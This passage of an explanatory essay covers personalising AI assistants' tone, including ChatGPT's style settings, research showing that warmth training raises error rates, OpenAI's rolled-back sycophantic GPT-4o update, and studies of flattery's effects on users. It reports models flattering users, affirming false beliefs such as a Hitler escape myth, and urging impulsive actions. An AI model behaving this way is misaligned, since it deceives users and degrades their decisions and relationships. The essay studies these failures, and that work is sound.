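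The averages don't show how much participants differed. Ten of the 20 mostly preferred the profiled replies, four the generic ones and two the self-described ones, while four had no clear preference. With only ten situations per person, chance probably explains part of this. But one participant who preferred generic replies compared them to a generic Halloween mask, which he or she could happily wear, whereas one moulded badly to the face was "deeply uncomfortable". For such people, a rough guess about their manner is worse than no guess, so developers who personalise replies by inference should let users switch this off.

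The self-described replies may have done badly because only the profiled replies had examples. If so, the coffee seller might do better to paste in feedback she once found useful than to list adjectives in her instructions.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about assistants because it tested whether replies sounded like the participants, not whether participants would enjoy receiving them. As Shang and colleagues point out, someone who writes long, rambling emails may want short answers from an AI.

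### Notes from earlier conversations

An assistant with memory stores details from past conversations and adds the relevant ones to later requests. It needs time to collect them and the user's permission to keep them. Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, reports in the post *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that what ChatGPT remembers strongly affects how people experience its personality. It seems attentive when it uses a relevant memory and awkward when the memory is misplaced. Some users dislike the feature enough to turn it off and delete every chat.

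The main danger for tone is that the system may treat a passing mood as a lasting preference. If the coffee seller asks the assistant to roast her business plan in March, she may not want it to roast her wedding speech in July. Memories can also conflict with a user's settings. OpenAI says a saved preference for serious, professional answers may override the "Friendly" style. She could therefore select Friendly, get formal replies and not know why.

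Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to show which memories and instructions it used for an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Since June, users have also been able to correct a summary of what it remembers. ChatGPT gives quick replies to common factual questions without using memory, unless the user turns quick replies off.

### A separate score for each person

Engineers can also build differences between people into the reward model. A simple version gives user *u* her own score for a reply *y*:

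$$r_u(y) = q(y) + \sum_k w_{uk}\,x_k(y)$$

Here *q* is the quality that everyone values, such as accuracy, $x_k$ is how strongly the reply shows style *k*, and $w_{uk}$ is how much this user likes that style. Suppose the hedged and blunt replies about the coffee van are equally accurate, and score 3 and 0 for warmth. For a user whose weight for warmth is +1, the hedged reply scores 3 points higher overall, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will choose it 95% of the time. If her weight is −1, the formula predicts that she will choose the blunt one just as often. The system can then write several replies and show her the one with the highest personal score.

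The assistant has to learn from a user's choices how much weight she gives each quality. Shang and colleagues say preference-based methods need hundreds to thousands of comparisons per person. Engineers can reduce that number by assuming that each user belongs to one of a few groups with known tastes. In the small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices. That is the rate we would expect if everyone had a favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On that assumption, one comparison would identify the favourite 80% of the time, and the majority of three would identify it about 90% of the time.

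Tone has several aspects, such as warmth, length, formatting and humour. If the system asked three questions about each of these four, it would need 12 answers and would get all four preferences right for only 64% of people. Even this estimate is optimistic, because real pairs of replies rarely differ in only one aspect.

Learned scores are also hard for users to inspect. They are tied to a particular model, so they may not carry over when the developer replaces it, while a written profile can be reused with the new model.

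### How one style spread to everyone

Training a model to please one group of users can change its manner for everybody else. OpenAI saw this happen with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff who investigated found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. A few months later, OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy style, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

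The company had used a separate reward to train the model in the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, that reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Engineers applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of these creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. One likely explanation is that engineers reuse a model's own answers as examples in later training, so a habit learned in one style can spread to its other answers.

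Stray mentions of goblins do little harm, but the same process could spread more important habits. For example, reassurance rewarded in training a friendly style could also reach users who chose a different style or never chose one.

### ChatGPT's settings since GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 as ChatGPT's new default model on August 7, 2025, with four optional personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* recounts that users who missed its predecessor, GPT-4o, complained that the new model was less conversational and friendly. On August 12, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Three days later, it made GPT-5 warmer by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", because users had found the model "too reserved and professional".

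OpenAI expanded the menu when it released GPT-5.1 on November 12. It renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, according to SD Times, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Simo wrote at the time that one default "clearly can't meet everyone's needs". She conceded that eight options couldn't either but said many people prefer simple, guided choices to a large number of settings.

On December 19, after some users complained about the tone of GPT-5.2, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Users can set each to more, less or default. *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, in TechRadar, found that the effect was immediate and that the settings could make ChatGPT sound like a human resources department or an overly dramatic friend.

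OpenAI cited these controls as a reason to withdraw GPT-4o for good. When it announced the decision on January 29, OpenAI (2026) said users could now choose a friendly style and adjust its warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

Some of GPT-4o's users denied that the settings were a substitute. One wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it", according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that others called the model an accessibility aid that supported people with chronic illness or disabilities. Users also objected to new safeguards that discourage close relationships with the chatbot, and no tone control would remove those safeguards. OpenAI could have tested how much of the complaint was about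 tone by asking these users to compare unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and from a newer model set to Friendly. GPT-4o's 0.1% share is small, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users it probably means several hundred thousand people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them was higher.

OpenAI also withdrew its Nerdy style on March 17, 2026, and moved everyone who had chosen it to the default.

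Most changes since then have been to the default itself. In May, a new default model used fewer needless emojis, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can trigger a backlash. The October 29 update made the free model more concise and less flattering. It was meant to cut openings such as "Excellent question!", according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. OpenAI had added "Good question" fourteen months earlier because people had asked for warmth.

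Free ChatGPT users could not get the new model's less flattering tone and keep the old model's accuracy. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its answers to a set of health questions were 12% shorter, and its score on them fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length. These results don't show that the change of tone caused the errors.

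By the end of October 2026, OpenAI had announced in its notes the removal of only one of the eight styles on the November 2025 menu, Nerdy. Users can combine the other seven with four controls, each with three positions, for a total of 567 combinations. None of the controls adjusts directness, which is what people would disagree about most in the coffee seller's feedback. To get a warm but direct verdict, she would have to try Candid with extra warmth or write her own instruction. Anthropic also lets Claude's users ask for a different voice, but not a different underlying character.

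### Most people keep the default

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses, which is the best available figure on the use of these styles. If all seven alternatives to the default had been equally popular, together they would have produced 17.5% of responses, and the default the other 82.5%. The real total for the alternatives could be higher or lower, because OpenAI didn't publish the other styles' shares. The 2.5% is also a share of responses rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. It leaves out everyone who kept the default style but wrote custom instructions.

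A user may leave the tone menu alone because she likes the default, doesn't know the menu exists, or doubts that it's worth the trouble. Low use therefore doesn't show that people are content.

A developer could reach people who never open the settings menu by showing each new user two versions of the same answer and asking which they prefer. If users picked the tone they actually like 80% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, one question would give 80% of them that tone, whether their taste was common or rare. The rest would have to correct the setting later.

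### One person, several tones

A single setting may not suit even one person. Simo says OpenAI's user research found that most people want one assistant that adapts, rather than several personas. For example, they want it to be more empathetic about health or relationships and more direct when searching for information.

The settings partly work against this, because since November 7, 2025, a change of personality has applied to all of a user's chats, including existing ones. If the coffee seller chooses Efficient for her accounts, it still applies when she writes about her father's funeral. The model may adapt anyway, and the style already has no effect on some tasks, such as writing code. She can also write a conditional instruction, such as "Be blunt about business and gentle about family."

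The workplace experiment suggests that even the wish for a personal style depends on the situation. Participants tended to prefer profiled replies for a short progress update or when a colleague questioned their approach, and generic ones for a last-minute schedule change or for planning a team celebration. Shang and colleagues suggest that neutral wording is safer when the emotional tone is unclear. These patterns are tentative, since the experiment covered 20 people and ten situations, but they give developers a reason to ask users about tone for particular kinds of task as well as in general.

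### Whether a chosen tone lasts

Users have long complained that models return to their old manner after a while. In November 2025, Simo acknowledged that a user-defined personality sometimes drifted over a conversation, and that ChatGPT might keep using dashes after being told not to. She said GPT-5.1 would stick to instructions more reliably, but gave no figures.

One likely cause is that the instructions are a short passage in a growing conversation, and recent messages also influence the model's tone. Anthropic's researchers found that emotional conversations can push a model away from its usual character, so tone may be least stable in the chats where it matters most. A developer could measure drift by asking the same question at the first, twentieth and fiftieth turn, with and without the user's instructions, and having people judge the tone without seeing the settings. Another remedy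 is to adjust the model's internal activity, as Kirk and colleagues did in their four-week trial, because the adjustment stays the same however long the conversation gets.

An assistant's tone can also change while the user's instructions stay the same, because a product update may change the model that interprets them. In late 2026, OpenAI began to merge ChatGPT's conversational mode with its Work mode, which carries out tasks, starting with a small group of Pro subscribers. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* takes its title from one subscriber's complaint. When the reporter asked "How are you?" in both old modes, Work gave a short, polite reply, while Chat added an emoji, a joke about Mondays and a question in return. Early users could get something like the old manner back by selecting a different model, but it was unclear how long that option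 would last.

### When somebody else sets the tone

When a company builds an AI assistant into its own product, the company's instructions take priority over the user's preferences. A bank that requires formal wording, for example, may not let customers choose a style. It has some reason to do this, since it is responsible for what the assistant tells customers and may want every branch and letter to sound alike. That reason is weaker when a customer asks for shorter or plainer wording that doesn't change the advice.

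Colleagues can set the tone for one another too. When OpenAI opened shared projects to all users in October 2025, it suggested using a project's instructions to keep tone and style consistent across contributors. That makes sense for a report that five people are writing together, but if the same instructions also determine how the assistant talks to each person, four of them may have to accept a tone that the fifth chose.

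Operators have sometimes had more choice of tone than individual users. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's ordinary menus in February 2026, business and education customers could still use it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, according to the company. OpenAI also left the model available through its programming interface at the time. Businesses could therefore still build products with GPT-4o's manner, which ChatGPT subscribers had asked to keep but could no longer select.

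## When the tone people like works against them

A coffee seller who asks her assistant to be warmer may get worse advice, when she probably expects the same advice in kinder words. When researchers trained five language models to sound warmer, all five made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 user conversations to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers. They analysed more than 400,000 responses in all.

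The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and subjects, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

The study's abstract gives an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes the worse cases, since the averages are lower. The press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reported this as 10% to 30% more mistakes, which is a different quantity. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17.4%, the increase is 7.4 percentage points, but the model makes 74% more mistakes. The average increase relative to the original error rates was about 60%.

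The warm models did worst compared with the originals when users expressed sadness, and so had the most reason to want kindness. The gap grew to 11.9 points for those messages. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, which the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm. When one user said he thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the original model replied that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model called the escape story an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified documents supported it.

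Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points. Most importantly, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, unemotional style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

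"Warm" had a broad meaning in this experiment. The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) called for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the informal style of a trusted friend. A model that learns to validate feelings in every reply could easily start validating beliefs too. The study doesn't show that saying "please" or thanking the coffee seller for her plan would make an assistant less accurate.

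### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training material. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and added a comparison that the original study lacked, a version with ChatGPT's replies left as they were. They trained three small models on each version. On questions about common misconceptions, the unaltered replies did at least as much harm as the warm ones:

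| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on unaltered replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% |

Both studies may be right, even though these results seem to contradict the cold models' good performance. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of larger models, while the critics tested only models with about 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Small models may lose accuracy from almost any retraining of this kind, which would hide any further loss caused by warmth.

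The critics' next experiment also had mixed results for warmth. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and the warm versions lost no more than 2 points on misconceptions. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. Versions that matched their tone to the task, for example firm for false claims and warm for emotional support, did better on all three models. The critics didn't include a version with an unaltered tone this time, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from warmth.

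Both teams also tried instructing models to be warm, which is how a friendly style in a product's menu works. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same kind of loss as in training, but smaller and less consistent. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found that a general instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 73.2% to 62.0%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best score of the eight they tried. The general instruction halved Llama's score on medical reasoning but raised its maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because any detailed instruction helped the model reason.

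So a warmth setting may be fairly safe if it applies only to the parts of an answer about feelings. The coffee seller's assistant could sympathise about her savings and still give her the arithmetic plainly. But the models in both studies are old or small, and neither team tested the settings that companies now offer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

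During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each measure affects what the model learns. The April update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

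Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply to the coffee seller scores 10 on the main measure and 6 with users, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply wins by 8.8 to 7.6. If they count for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 8.2 to 7.6. The engineers could change which reply wins by adjusting this weight, without anyone deciding that flattery was good.

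OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

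The trial with users was a poor check because, like the thumbs-up ratings, it recorded what people liked at the time. The coffee seller could give a flattering answer a thumbs-up in seconds, but it might take her two months to run out of money, and she would hardly go back to change her rating. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch some mistakes, but it would miss others, because a user whose assistant wrongly took his side in a quarrel may stay satisfied for years.

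OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release. But sycophancy has persisted since the update. *FIGS* tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that without special instructions they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. It recorded 94% of the failures after the first reply, so a developer who tests only single replies would miss most of them.

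### What flattery does to judgment

The best experiments measure both whether people like a flattering assistant and how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which an online community had found them at fault, then read an AI's reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who read an affirming reply rated themselves about 62% more in the right and were about 28% less willing to make amends.

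In another of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at about 25% and 10%. Participants still rated the affirming AI's replies about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

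The first experiment also varied tone separately from content. Some replies were warm and human-like, and others were neutral and machine-like. The difference had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a developer can let users choose a friendly voice as long as the assistant still disagrees when it should. It also means a tool-like presentation offers little protection, because wrong verdicts misled people even when the tone was impersonal. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair.

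Every reply either affirmed or disapproved, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry.

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. All three versions had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. People in the sycophantic group felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

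Their satisfaction with their real social lives averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the measure was classed as exploratory before the trial began. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, where flattery is likely to do the most damage. Effects in everyday use could be weaker, or could grow over a longer period.

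### Disagreement costs approval

Users may like an assistant less if it doesn't flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. People rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also found the accurate version less satisfying than any of the others.

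On separate test questions, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without that pressure, all four versions did equally well on a test of general knowledge.

Neither sycophantic version was significantly more popular than the default, which already agreed with users a great deal. So a developer may gain little approval by adding flattery, but lose some by removing it. The accurate version's instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. If it was the manner, disagreeing more warmly might recover the lost approval.

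Naveed and Fain detected no harm from flattery in their second study, in which 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with an AI's feedback. The emails improved by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and their final quality was much the same whichever version of the AI people had used. But writing a complaint about headphones is easy, and Naveed and Fain accept that harder tasks might show a difference.

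People don't always realise that an assistant is flattering them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and most didn't notice the difference. One noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot warned her more about mistakes, but thought the way she asked might explain it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), however, people rated chatbots for sycophancy on a questionnaire, and the average scores of highly and mildly sycophantic ones were 2.32 standard deviations apart, a very large gap. People can apparently recognise flattery when asked about it, but miss it when they are busy with something else.

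### Users who want the praise

People who enjoy praise are not necessarily foolish. Some users who missed GPT-4o described it as support for a chronic illness or disability, and in the three-week trial, agreement made people feel understood. A user who lives alone and likes to hear something kind every evening may know exactly what she is getting from the assistant.

If the coffee seller has chosen a good machine and priced her drinks sensibly, an honest assistant should tell her so. But developers who try to remove flattery can remove deserved praise with it. When *FIGS* instructed its eight models to put accuracy first, all of them became less sycophantic but failed more often to give appropriate validation. The paper calls this the "paternalism trap". Even with a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth, two of the four models tested still failed in this way more often.

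### When a developer may overrule a user's taste

A developer has no good reason to override a user's preference for gentle wording if she still learns what she needs to know. Developers can test this by showing the hedged answer about the coffee van to one group of people and the blunt answer to another, then asking both groups whether the plan is likely to work and what they would do next. If the groups give similar replies, the difference in tone is harmless and users should have whichever version they like.

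If readers of the hedged answer come away thinking the plan is sound, the developer should change the wording. The new wording can be direct and still polite. Only a user who dislikes the verdict itself would not get what she wants, because she wants agreement, and giving her that would mean changing the advice.

Critics may call this paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who strongly opposed paternalism towards adults, discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But once the man knows of the danger, he may decide for himself whether to take the risk.

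The coffee seller who turned up the warmth didn't ask for a false forecast, just as Naveed and Fain say their participants didn't knowingly prefer incorrect answers. An assistant that tells her about the missing pitch fee is therefore respecting her choice. She may still open the van. She may also ask to hear only what's good about it, and the assistant can do so because she knows that it is leaving something out. She can also ask for a story in which the van makes her rich.

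Some of the harm falls on other people. If an assistant wrongly persuades a man that he was right in a quarrel with his sister, she may never get an apology. Protecting her isn't paternalism, because she didn't choose the assistant or its tone.

A more serious objection is that a company that claims to know what is good for its users can be wrong, and it has its own interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it brings people back. They want regulators to require tests for it before release. Outside tests would also help if a company used its users' welfare as an excuse for a cold, cautious manner that mainly protects it from complaints.

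*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* concludes that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, because most people in its final experiment chose the sycophantic AI. But those people had exchanged only a few messages with each version, and nobody had told them what three weeks of flattery might do. The experiment therefore can't show what informed users would choose. The paper suggests testing warnings. A difference of 0.19 on a seven-point scale is a good reason to make the default less flattering and to explain why, but a weak one for refusing a flattering style to an adult who has read the explanation and still wants it.

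### Minors and the law

The argument from informed choice is weaker for children, who have less experience of flattery and may find it harder to see why a chatbot that always takes their side is a poor judge. The participants in the experiments with flattering assistants were adults, so the results don't show how large the effects on children are. Until there is evidence, a developer could reasonably be more cautious with minors. The assistant can still be warm. For example, it could joke with a 14-year-old and encourage her with her homework, but not play her boyfriend or tell her that it gets lonely when she leaves.

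California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, draws a similar line between adults and minors. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts those that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind her at least every three hours that she isn't talking to a person and should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Operators also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

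In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would go further. The draft would forbid companies from designing such services to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI for emotional companionship.

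California's law lets an adult choose a chatbot that flatters her, as long as she knows it is a machine. The Chinese draft would restrict the company's aims even if she knew and didn't mind. Its ban on designing for dependence could therefore apply to a warm manner even if the chatbot says nothing false, but a regulator would have to distinguish a service people depend on from one they simply like.
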